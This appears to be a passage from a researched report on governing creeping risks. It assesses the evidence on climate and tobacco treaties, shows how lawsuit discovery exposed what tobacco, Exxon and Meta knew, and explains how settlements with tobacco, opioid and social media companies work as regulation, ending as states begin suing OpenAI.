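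The Paris Agreement's weak obligations did not keep the United States in it. The country left in 2020 under President Trump, rejoined in February 2021 under President Biden, and left again on 27 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. On 7 January 2026, Trump also ordered withdrawal from 66 international organizations and treaties, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). These included the UN climate convention, which the United States had been the first industrialized country to ratify, in 1992. No other country has announced that it wants to leave, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate action*.

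The convention requires a year's notice of withdrawal. The United States gave notice on 27 February 2026, so it remains a member until 27 February 2027, as a United Nations document confirms (*United States of America*, 2026). Although still a member, it sent no official delegation to the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. American governors and members of Congress attended and promised that the country would rejoin the Paris Agreement (Volcovici, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, 2026).

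It will be harder for the United States to rejoin the Paris Agreement than it was in 2021. Only members of the convention can belong to the agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree about whether that requires a new Senate vote. The convention was supposed to be the part of the design that survived changes of government.

### Did Kyoto reduce emissions?

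Every country that remained bound by its Kyoto target for the first period met it, though some had to buy credits from abroad. This is weak evidence of the protocol's effect, because emissions in Russia and eastern Europe had collapsed along with heavy industry before the Kyoto conference. To measure the effect, researchers have to estimate what countries would have emitted without the protocol.

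Synthetic control compares a country, such as Germany, with a weighted mix of places without targets whose past emissions closely match its own. Researchers then check whether Germany's emissions fall below the mix's once its target applies. Almer and Winkler, in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, used this method with data on countries and US states and found very little evidence that the targets had cut carbon dioxide from the major emitters. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a generalized version that allows common shocks to affect countries differently. She estimated that emissions in the ratifying countries were about 7% lower than they would have been without the protocol, according to Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*.

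Kim, Tanaka and Matsuoka (2020), in *Environmental and economic effectiveness of the Kyoto Protocol*, matched countries with targets to similar countries without them and compared how both groups changed. They also found lower emissions in the countries with targets, along with lower economic output in the long run. Few countries without targets resemble Germany or Japan, so the results of all these studies depend heavily on how researchers construct the comparison.

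The European Union set up its carbon market largely to meet its Kyoto target. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimate that the market prevented about 1.2 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of the total. This was almost half of the reduction that EU governments promised under Kyoto.

Kyoto probably reduced emissions modestly in some of the countries with targets. The effect on the atmosphere was even smaller if factories moved elsewhere. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found that countries with targets cut emissions at home but imported more goods whose production emitted carbon, which left their total carbon footprints about the same.

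### Did the tobacco convention reduce smoking?

The tobacco convention had 181 members by 2019, leaving hardly any non-members to compare them with. Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019) therefore compared cigarette consumption before and after the convention in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control on global cigarette consumption*. They collected figures on cigarettes per adult from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which together account for over 95% of the world's cigarette consumption.

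They first tested whether the yearly change in worldwide consumption shifted after governments adopted the convention in 2003. It did not, nor did it shift after negotiations began in 1999 or after each country became bound. They then predicted consumption after 2003 from each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development. By 2008 the average adult was smoking 150 more cigarettes a year than predicted. The model's margin of error was 364 cigarettes, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

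The worldwide average combined opposite results for rich and poorer countries. By 2013 adults in rich countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while adults in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that companies may have moved their marketing to countries with weaker rules, so the treaty could have done harm there. But rising incomes also made cigarettes more affordable in poorer countries, and new members of the European Union had to adopt the EU's strict tobacco rules regardless of the convention.

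Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification*. They looked at smokers under 25, who respond most to new policies, and compared the ten years before and after each country's ratification. Outside China, they estimated 24 million fewer young smokers after a decade than expected from earlier trends (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 47.6 million).

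Paraje and colleagues criticize the earlier study by Hoffman and colleagues for using 2003 as its starting point, when only five countries had ratified. Hoffman and colleagues also tested the dates on which countries became bound, which weakens this objection. The new study's data come from a model that fills the gaps between surveys, and this smoothing can blur the sort of break that researchers are looking for. Results were similar in 65 countries with better surveys, but the headline figure also depends on extending a curved trend ten years into the future.

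The two studies also differ on where smoking fell. Paraje and colleagues found the largest improvement in the poorest countries, while youth smoking in rich countries declined more slowly than before. The results depend so much on the data and the age group that neither study is strong evidence of the treaty's effect on smoking worldwide.

There is better evidence that the convention spread tobacco-control laws, because laws have exact dates and countries ratified at different times. Uang, Hiilamo and Glantz found in *Accelerated Adoption of Smoke-Free Laws* (2016) that ratification made a country more likely to ban smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars. The effect on workplace bans halved every 3.1 years, leaving about a tenth after ten years.

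Stanton Glantz's *FCTC stimulated smoking bans and pictorial warnings but not tax increases or ad bans* (2021) describes a later analysis of 193 countries that accounted for the laws each had before joining the treaty. Smoking bans and picture warnings became more likely with time since ratification, but higher taxes and advertising bans did not. Glantz suggests that health ministries handle most of the treaty, while finance ministries, which tend to be more sympathetic to business, handle taxes. The analysis did not cover enforcement.

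This may explain much of the disagreement over smoking itself. Paraje and colleagues call higher taxes the most effective way to reduce smoking. In their data, youth smoking prevalence fell about three times as far below its earlier trend in countries that raised taxes substantially. A treaty that mainly spreads warnings and smoking bans would have a smaller effect, which is harder to detect.

Other benefits do not appear in consumption figures. When the tobacco company Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's strict packaging rules before an arbitration panel, Uruguay relied heavily on the convention and won in 2016. Seven experts appointed to assess the convention interviewed officials and campaigners in 12 countries. *Impact assessment of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Puska and Daube, 2018) reports that the group had no doubt the convention had been a strong catalyst for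 tobacco control in many of them. But many of the interviewees worked on tobacco control and had reason to value the treaty, and Puska and Daube accept that much of the progress would have happened without it.

### What the design itself contributed

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of international treaties and combined the results of the 82 better studies. Most treaties outside trade and finance had failed to produce their intended effects. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed to improve the results of these treaties. Oversight and transparency, which are most of what a framework convention offers at first, made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to do worse.

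These findings are a warning, but they do not prove that enforcement makes treaties succeed. Governments accept sanctions most readily when they already intend to comply, so treaties with sanctions might have done better even without them. The review also did not compare framework conventions with treaties that set limits from the start, so it cannot isolate the effect of beginning with a framework.

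Comparing the four conventions is a rougher test. They share a design but had very different results, so the design cannot explain the ozone treaty's success. HFCs allow the most useful comparison because both the ozone and climate treaties covered them. Kyoto included HFCs in its targets, but the members of the Montreal Protocol were the ones who agreed to phase them down worldwide. Both treaties had a secretariat, regular meetings and scientific advice, but only the ozone treaty also had trade restrictions and few producers to deal with.

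The design more plausibly deserves credit for bringing governments into talks early and keeping them there. Cold War opponents were measuring each other's sulfur pollution before they agreed that it was a serious problem, and ozone negotiators already had a forum when the ozone hole was reported. The extra step added little delay, since all three conventions that led to binding limits on emissions or production did so within six years. The longer delays on climate came after the Kyoto Protocol was agreed, because it took seven years to enter into force and the largest emitters refused to accept its limits.

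## From 1994: company documents released by lawsuits

A company facing a lawsuit in an American court cannot simply refuse to open its files. Each side must give the other its relevant internal documents, in a procedure called discovery. Some of the best evidence of what companies knew about creeping risks has come from this procedure.

### Discovery and privilege

The plaintiff requests documents on particular subjects, and the company's lawyers search for them. Attorney-client privilege lets the lawyers withhold confidential communications in which the company sought or received legal advice. The usual argument for the privilege is that clients who fear exposure won't be frank with their lawyers, who then can't advise them on how to obey the law. The company lists the withheld documents in a privilege log, which describes each one without revealing the advice.

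Opponents can challenge these entries, and the company must then show that the privilege applies. A judge may read the documents in private to decide whether it does. Copying a research report to a lawyer does not make it privileged, and a company can lose the privilege by failing to log documents properly or by disclosing the advice. Under the crime-fraud exception, the privilege does not apply if a client used a lawyer's advice to commit or hide a crime or fraud. A judge can apply this exception without proof of the crime or fraud; in the District of Columbia, for example, probable cause is enough.

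Even then, the public may not see any of the documents, because judges often restrict them to the parties and their lawyers, and most cases settle before trial. A document usually becomes public only if somebody uses it in open court, a judge unseals it or a settlement requires its release.

### The tobacco files

The first large release of tobacco papers came from a leak rather than legal discovery. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a Kentucky law firm that worked for the cigarette company Brown and Williamson, secretly copied about 4,000 pages. In May 1994 newspapers began reporting on them, and a sender using the name "Mr. Butts" sent a box of copies to the office of the tobacco researcher Stanton Glantz at the University of California, San Francisco.

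A few weeks earlier, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The papers included a 1963 memo in which Brown and Williamson's top lawyer, Addison Yeaman, wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The company sued to get the papers back and lost, and the university put them online in July 1995.

A far larger release came from Minnesota, where the state and a health insurer sued the industry in August 1994. Their lawyers asked for almost everything, and the companies eventually produced about 35 million pages, stored in depositories in Minneapolis and Guildford, England. The companies claimed privilege over many more. After a court-appointed reviewer examined samples, the judge ordered the release of about 39,000 of the withheld documents, largely under the crime-fraud exception. The US Supreme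 Court refused to intervene in April 1998, and the companies settled a month later.

Unusually, the settlement opened the depositories to the public. A national settlement later that year required the companies to post their documents online. The University of California, San Francisco gathered them into a searchable archive, which now holds more than 14 million documents. Researchers could therefore look for patterns across decades and check any quotation in its context.

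The US Justice Department used the files in a case it brought in 1999 under the federal racketeering law, which Congress wrote mainly to fight organized crime. The law applies when members of a group commit repeated crimes, such as fraud by mail or broadcast, as part of a common scheme. The trial lasted about nine months. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages that the main cigarette companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for over fifty years.

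Kessler found that the companies had denied the health effects of smoking and second-hand smoke despite knowing about them, and had denied that nicotine was addictive while adjusting how much of it cigarettes delivered. She also found that they had marketed "light" cigarettes as less harmful without grounds, aimed advertising at young people while denying it, suppressed research and destroyed documents. Lawyers, she wrote, had played "an absolutely central role" throughout.

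An appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2009. The victory was still limited, because the same court had already ruled that the government could not use this law to recover the companies' past profits. Kessler banned words such as "light" from packs and ordered the companies to publish corrections, but the companies fought over the wording of the corrections until 2017.

### From whether smoking harms to what companies knew

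The files changed what people could prove about the tobacco companies, though they added little to the medical case against cigarettes, which the Surgeon General's committee had settled thirty years earlier. In earlier lawsuits, the companies' lawyers had argued both that nobody had proved smoking harmful and that every smoker knew the risk. Neither argument is a defense against a charge of fraud, which depends on whether a company made statements that it knew to be false. Unlike epidemiological research, a dated memo can show what a company knew when it made a statement.

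A charge of fraud also avoids the difficulty of proving that a creeping risk harmed a particular person. A smoker who sues over lung cancer has to show that cigarettes caused that cancer, whereas the Justice Department only had to show a scheme to deceive the public.

### Exxon's projections

The equivalent documents on climate change came mainly from archives and retired employees. In 1977 James Black, a senior Exxon scientist, told top managers that scientists generally agreed that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was the most likely way people were changing the climate. The news site InsideClimate News began reporting on Exxon's research in September 2015, and the *Los Angeles Times* followed in October. Lawsuits and official investigations came after the reporting.

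Exxon accused the reporters of picking out convenient passages and invited people to read all the documents. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes did so for a 2017 study, which found that about 80% of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused climate change, while 81% of the company's editorial-style newspaper advertisements expressed doubt about it.

Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes then tested the accuracy of the company's own projections in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They searched internal documents and journal articles by company scientists for every graph that projected global temperature, and found 16 projections from 1977 to 2003. They digitized each line and compared its slope with the warming that followed. They also compared how much warming each projection gave for a given rise in carbon dioxide, because the company's scientists could not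 have known future emissions. Depending on the test, between 63% and 83% of the projections were consistent with later observations. On average, the projections showed warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade.

The study also gave each projection a skill score, which for a warming rate works roughly like this:

skill = 1 − |projected rate − observed rate| / observed rate

A perfect forecast scores 100%, and a forecast of no warming scores zero. If the world warms by 0.20°C a decade, a projection of 0.15 scores 75%. The company's projections averaged 72%, plus or minus 6. Projections published in 1988 by the NASA scientist James Hansen scored between 38% and 66%. Yet in 1999 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, still dismissed such projections as based on "completely unproven climate models".

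ExxonMobil, as the company is now called, replied that those who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. It also noted that a New York judge had rejected a fraud claim against it in 2019, but that case concerned what the company told investors about the cost of future climate rules.

A better objection is that much of this knowledge was not secret. The company's scientists published in academic journals from 1982, although Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) say in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that the company chose not to disclose its findings. Some of the 16 projections also came from outside researchers. Governments could have learned the same things elsewhere. The study is therefore strong evidence that the company's public statements contradicted what its own scientists told it, and weaker evidence that its silence delayed climate policy.

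### Meta's research files

The newest documents concern whether Meta's products, which include Facebook and Instagram, harm teenagers' mental health. School districts, families and most US states have sued the company, and judges have had to decide how much of its research Meta's lawyers can withhold.

In the District of Columbia's case, Judge Yvonne Williams applied the crime-fraud exception in October 2025. She found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research specifically to limit the company's liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reported that Meta disagreed and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed". The District's highest court declined to overturn the order in July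 2026, but only because Meta had not shown a "clear and indisputable" right to that relief, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*.

In the separate federal litigation in California, a judge told Meta in September 2026 to re-examine its privilege claims on 300 documents. The plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. Unredacted files from that litigation became public in late October.

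The press focused on Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist whose 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* helped persuade governments to restrict children's use of social media. In minutes from March 2023, Meta staff discuss how to "get the academic community to disavow Haidt" through a "whisper strategy". Slashdot's *Meta Discussed 'Whisper Strategy' to Discredit Social Media Critic Jonathan Haidt* (2026), which quotes the *Guardian*, says it is unclear whether Meta acted on these ideas. Auerbach's *Meta's Jonathan Haidt 'smear campaign' is Big Tech overreach* (2026) points out that the planners worked in a research team and were not Meta's top executives.

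Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science who helped build the computer model of tobacco propaganda, thinks other parts of the files matter more. *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor 2026) concentrates on attempts to choose studies that could not find harm. Meta's lawyers were trying to "block or redesign" research with the University of Chicago on young people. In one exchange about it, the researchers asked whether the lawyers would approve questions only about positive outcomes, or a long-term study that left out Facebook and Instagram. They understood that the lawyers would reject any study that followed the same people over time.

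In another document, staff hoped to work with the National Academy of Sciences and "greatly shape" the questions it would explore. Elsewhere, when comparing survey questions, they preferred to ask whether Meta and parents had the same interests rather than how well Meta solved the problems on its platforms, because the second question implied that something was wrong.

O'Connor's model dealt with the selection of finished results, but a company that chooses the questions can prevent inconvenient results from being produced at all. A ban on long-term studies is especially effective at preventing evidence of a risk that grows slowly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make a related point about experiments in which people give up a platform for a few weeks. If depression builds up over years of use, a short break may not undo it, and the experiment would then show little harm.

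They also accuse Meta of using different standards of proof for good and bad news. One study of benefits to well-being accepted results with a p-value below 0.10, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 10% of the time. When Meta worked with academics on the 2020 election, the team corrected for having tested many outcomes at once. People who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump, but the correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the team reported no significant effect. The stricter test is better practice, and the fair complaint is that Meta did not use it for the benefits too.

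### Is the comparison with tobacco fair?

O'Connor titled another article about the files *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*. Pedro De Bruyckere, an education writer who doubts some of Haidt's claims, was also reminded of the tobacco industry (De Bruyckere, 2026, *Meta wilde wetenschappers tegen Jonathan Haidt opzetten*, a Dutch-language post).

But independent studies had already found a strong link between smoking and lung cancer when the tobacco companies began their campaign, whereas independent researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. The technology scholar danah boyd, who calls Meta "unethical to the core", argues that technology use can't explain the problems of the teenagers she has studied (boyd (2026), in *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*). For some of them, she says, a phone is a lifeline, and cigarettes have no comparable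 benefit.

Meta resembles the tobacco companies more closely in its methods than in the proven harm of its products. Critics of tobacco had strong evidence of harm decades before they obtained the companies' files, whereas the science on Instagram is still in dispute even though critics already have Meta's files. Lawyers who fear liability may block research on a harmless product too, so the documents cannot show that Instagram makes teenagers ill. But if Meta's own lawyers stopped people from collecting long-term evidence, the lack of it does little to support Meta's defence.

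### Industry ties in social media research

Some of the researchers who criticized Meta's methods also measured industry ties in the field. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. About 49% of the articles had at least one such author, but only 20% of the articles disclosed a tie. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie covered by the journals' disclosure rules.

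About 30% of named peer reviewers had recent industry ties. Assuming anonymous reviewers are similar, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only about one article in five had no authors, editors or reviewers with industry ties.

A tie doesn't prove bias, and the study defines ties so broadly that an article about Facebook counts as having one if an author once collaborated with a Microsoft employee. The study also can't show whether companies change what researchers work on or support those whose interests already suit them. Articles on how platforms operate had unusually few ties, while those on people sharing misinformation had unusually many, which fits the suspicion that companies prefer research on users. Mental health articles had about the average share, so these figures show no sign of a special effort to buy influence over that research.

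### Selective quotation, delay and missing records

Lawyers choose which documents to file, and reporters choose the most striking lines from them. The Meta minutes about a plan to discredit Jonathan Haidt mention getting "Gellman" to write a critical article, presumably the statistician Andrew Gelman. Gelman once received research funding from Facebook but says nobody there ever contacted him about Haidt. *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt* (Heer, 2026) reports that the psychologist Candice Odgers had to deny that Meta paid for her criticism of Haidt, although the notes do not seem to refer to her directly. The plan has therefore damaged the reputations of researchers who had no part in it. Heer adds that Haidt's research may really be weak, and that this will now be harder to discuss.

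The complete tobacco archive is the best remedy for selective quotation, but it was released very late. The public waited 31 years for Yeaman's memo and 38 for Black's warning to Exxon's managers. The Meta minutes became public after only three and a half years, soon enough to influence laws that governments are still debating. But that speed depended on several judges rejecting broad claims of privilege, and thousands of Meta's documents remain in dispute.

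Companies also learn from one another's embarrassments. In 1985 a Brown and Williamson lawyer proposed removing "deadwood" from the research files and told staff to make no notes about it. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had let employees' chats be deleted automatically despite a duty to preserve them for a lawsuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, filed in support of Meta in the District of Columbia, cites a guide for company lawyers on how to avoid creating "the Internal Document from Hell".

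Teaching employees to write carefully is legitimate, but a company can go further and avoid researching its product's harms. Former and current Meta employees told Congress that lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children using its virtual reality headsets. Meta says any deletions were meant to protect minors' privacy. Discovery unintentionally gives companies a reason to avoid research into harms, because it creates evidence against them. Researchers could study smokers without tobacco companies' help, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that technology companies, including AI companies, control most of the data outsiders would need.

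## From 1998: settlements that work as regulation

Besides opening a company's files, lawsuits can lead to settlements that raise the price of a product, through large payments, and restrict how the company behaves. American states won both payments and rules of conduct from the cigarette makers in 1998, and have since used similar methods against opioid and social media companies.

### How scattered injuries add up in court

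A person who suffers a small share of a widespread harm rarely has enough reason to sue. Suppose that proving that a product causes a disease costs $5 million in documents and expert witnesses, and that a typical victim could win $200,000. No victim would sue alone, but if 2,000 victims split the cost, each pays $2,500.

A mass tort brings together many similar injury claims against the same defendants. In the US federal courts, a panel of judges can send cases from across the country to a single judge, who supervises discovery once for all of them. The plaintiffs keep their separate claims, but thousands of separate trials would take decades. Judges therefore begin with a bellwether trial, a test case whose verdict does not bind the other plaintiffs but helps both sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth. If a jury awards $6 million and the lawyers expect one in ten of the 3,000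 remaining plaintiffs to win as much, the company faces about $1.8 billion in further damages.

Even when claims are grouped, each plaintiff still has to prove what made them ill. Between the mid-1950s and 1994, individuals brought more than 800 claims against cigarette makers, according to the Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019). The companies generally won, often by arguing that smokers were responsible for their own choices.

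In 1994 Mississippi instead sued the tobacco companies for its own costs of treating smokers under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Other states followed. Because the plaintiff was a state, the companies could not blame it for choosing to smoke. *A Complex Achievement*, a legal history of the resulting settlement, describes this as a shift from smokers' personal responsibility to the industry's corporate responsibility.

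A state can also rely on averages. If smokers are R times as likely as non-smokers to get a disease, smoking accounts for roughly (R − 1)/R of smokers' cases. For lung cancer, with R at about 10.8, that is 91%. For a disease with R at 1.3, it is only 23%, and an individual plaintiff would probably lose, because civil courts require proof that the product more likely than not caused that person's illness. A state that paid to treat 10,000 smokers with that disease could still claim the cost of about 2,300 of them without knowing which patients smoking had made ill. This approach suits creeping risks well, and cities and states have since sued oil companies over climate damage on similar reasoning. But no jury ruled on the states' tobacco claims, because the companies settled first.

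### The 1998 tobacco settlement

In June 1997 the companies and a group of states asked Congress to approve a nationwide settlement, but Congress did not pass it. Four states made their own deals. On 23 November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest cigarette makers, and dozens of smaller makers joined later. The states gave up their claims for past and future health costs, while individual smokers kept the right to sue.

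The companies must pay the states every year for as long as they sell cigarettes in the United States. The scheduled payments through 2025 total more than $204 billion, according to the Massachusetts government's page on *The Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement*, but actual payments shrink as sales fall. In 2018 the companies paid about $7.2 billion instead of the scheduled $9 billion.

A company's payments depend on how many cigarettes it ships now, not on how many it sold while it was misleading people, so they work much like a cigarette tax. The largest companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed, so smokers, including many the companies had deceived, have borne much of the cost.

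The agreement also bans billboards, advertisements on public transport, cartoon characters such as Joe Camel, paid product placement in films, branded merchandise and any marketing aimed at young people. The companies had to dissolve three industry bodies, including the Council for Tobacco Research, whose predecessor began paying for research into causes of lung cancer other than smoking in 1954. But the agreement left considerable gaps. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA)* notes that shops near schools could still put up outdoor signs of up to fourteen square feet, that the Marlboro cowboy could stay, and that there were no specific limits on newspaper and magazine advertisements.

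Courts in every participating state turned the agreement into an order that a judge can enforce. California went to court to enforce its order against R.J. Reynolds, and the court told the company to take reasonable measures to reduce young people's exposure to its advertising.

Finally, the companies had to pay $250 million for a charitable foundation and $1.45 billion for public education. In 2000, the foundation, now called the Truth Initiative, launched a national advertising campaign against youth smoking.

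### Did it reduce smoking?

The share of high school students who had smoked in the past 30 days rose through the early 1990s and was 36.4% in 1997. It had fallen to 8.8% by 2017, according to Tamara Schlinger, a lawyer at the National Association of Attorneys General, who calls the settlement "extremely effective". *The Master Settlement Agreement*, also from the association, gives a figure of 6.0% for 2019. The association represents the officials who negotiated the settlement, and Schlinger accepts that other policies contributed. States raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking indoors, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco in 2009, and many teenagers later took up e-cigarettes. Every state settled at about the same time and prices rose everywhere, so researchers have no unaffected state for comparison.

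The effect of the price increase is the easiest to defend. Economists commonly estimate that a 10% rise in price cuts cigarette sales in rich countries by about 4%. A pack cost about $2.20 in 1998, so an extra 45 cents should have cut sales by about 8%. In a 2004 study, the economists Frank Sloan and Justin Trogdon found that the higher prices after the settlements reduced adult smoking, most of all among people aged 18 to 20 and over 65.

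Researchers could test the advertising campaign better because it reached some parts of the country more than others. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared these areas in a 2005 study. Youth smoking had fallen from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002, and the researchers attributed about 22% of the decline, or 1.6 of the 7.3 percentage points, to the campaign. The foundation's president co-wrote the study, which is a reason for some caution.

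On this evidence, the settlement probably reduced smoking by a worthwhile amount, mostly by raising cigarette prices, which a legislature could have done with a tax.

### What the states did with the money

The agreement's stated purpose was to reduce youth smoking, but it let state legislatures spend the payments however they liked. By July 2018 the companies had paid more than $126 billion. The Public Health Law Center says states earmarked less than 1% of the money for tobacco prevention, though its yearly figures, which fall from about 6% in 2001 to 1.9% in 2015, imply a somewhat larger share. In 2017 the average state received well over twice what the CDC recommended spending on prevention but spent about a quarter of the recommended amount. Seventeen states spent none of their settlement money on prevention.

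Many states had also sold their future payments. By 2010, eighteen states, the District of Columbia and three territories had issued bonds worth $40 billion that they expected to repay from the settlement. The payments would not cover the bonds if people smoked less than forecast, so rating agencies downgraded many of the bonds.

This gave governments a stake in the industry's financial health. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict that smokers had won over "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might miss its next settlement payment, and dozens of state attorneys general sided with it by asking the court to lower the bond. States still raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking in public places, so their dependence on the payments did not stop tobacco control.

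Another complaint is that the states and the companies imposed something close to a national cigarette tax only five months after a tobacco bill failed in the Senate. The settlement's advertising rules also went further than legislators could easily have gone. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down much of Massachusetts's law on outdoor tobacco advertising, partly because of the First Amendment's protection of free speech, but the settlement's billboard ban stayed in force because the companies had agreed to it. The National Association of Attorneys General considers this immunity from constitutional defences an advantage.

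### Opioids

Governments applied lessons from the tobacco settlement when they sued companies over addictive opioid painkillers. A federal judge in Ohio handled more than 3,000 of these suits, mostly brought by cities and counties. In 2021 three drug distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, and the drug maker Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $5 billion. At least 85% of the money must be spent on addressing the opioid epidemic. The distributors also had to send data on their shipments to an independent clearinghouse, which looks for suspicious orders. The payments do not rise with opioid sales, so they give states no financial reason to want higher sales.

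The money still came late. Opioid prescriptions had peaked around 2012, and by 2021 illegally made fentanyl was causing most opioid deaths, which rules for distributors could do little to prevent.

### Meta in 2026

Thousands of individuals and more than a thousand school districts have sued social media companies, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026). Their main obstacle was Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. The plaintiffs therefore challenged the platforms' design, including endless feeds and videos that play automatically.

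The first bellwether trial took place in Los Angeles and concerned a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app.

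Six million dollars is trivial for these companies, but they were worried about the cases waiting behind this one. Lawyers choose a first case deliberately, though, and Matthew Schettenhelm, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought this one was probably exceptionally strong, so multiplying its award by the number of plaintiffs would overstate what the rest are worth.

The states forced the larger settlement. Four of them took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August, and eight days later the company settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. Meta admitted no wrongdoing and will pay up to $17.1 billion, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). (Meta puts the figure at about $18 billion, the same total that the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors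 and Deception* (2026) gives for this deal and a separate one with Texas.) Meta had told the court that penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). Spread over ten years, the maximum payment is less than 1% per year of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

Most of the new rules last ten years. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for under-18s across Facebook and Instagram, and a default block from midnight to 6 a.m. Teenagers need a parent's permission to lift the two-hour limit. Neither restriction covers direct messages, and Meta can keep endless feeds. Meta must also get better at telling how old its users are. An outside auditor will have access to its staff, data and internal documents, but the auditor's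 recommendations are not binding and the public will probably not see the reports.

The states receive about $5 billion of the total only if Meta's rivals YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and pay matching amounts. Meta argues that teenagers who meet a limit on one app move to another. This is plausible, but the condition would also keep Meta from losing users to its rivals. DuPont similarly preferred an ozone treaty that bound European producers too. Daphne Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, could find no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose specific rules on its competitors. TikTok then made a similar deal with Alabama, which receives $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Keller considers TikTok's promises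 about its product weaker than Meta's.

Keller also objects that such deals let governments obtain by contract what the First Amendment would stop them from passing as law, and that users, including teenagers, get no real chance to challenge them. A judge approved the Meta settlement within a day of its announcement. The objection is stronger here than it was for tobacco, because a ban on cigarette billboards restricts what companies may say, while a time limit on Instagram also restricts what teenagers can read and write.

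The largest penalty came from a case about Meta's statements on privacy and other policies, rather than teenagers' mental health. New Mexico had stayed out of the settlement and won a separate $375 million child-safety verdict in March. It had also sued Meta in 2021 for deceptive statements, after the discovery that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from millions of Facebook users. In September 2026 a jury found 26 of 29 statements misleading and counted more than 43 million violations of state law. At the maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty would have been over $219 billion. In October the judge set it at $25 billion, and it grows by 15% a year until Meta pays, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026).

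The count comes to about 1.7 million violations per statement in a state with 2.1 million residents and 1.4 million active Facebook users, so it includes many people who may never have seen the statements. Lawyers interviewed for *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Jones, 2026) expected this to be Meta's best argument on appeal.

### Suits against AI companies

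On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. By then private plaintiffs and others had more than 20 suits pending against the company, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but share lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common.

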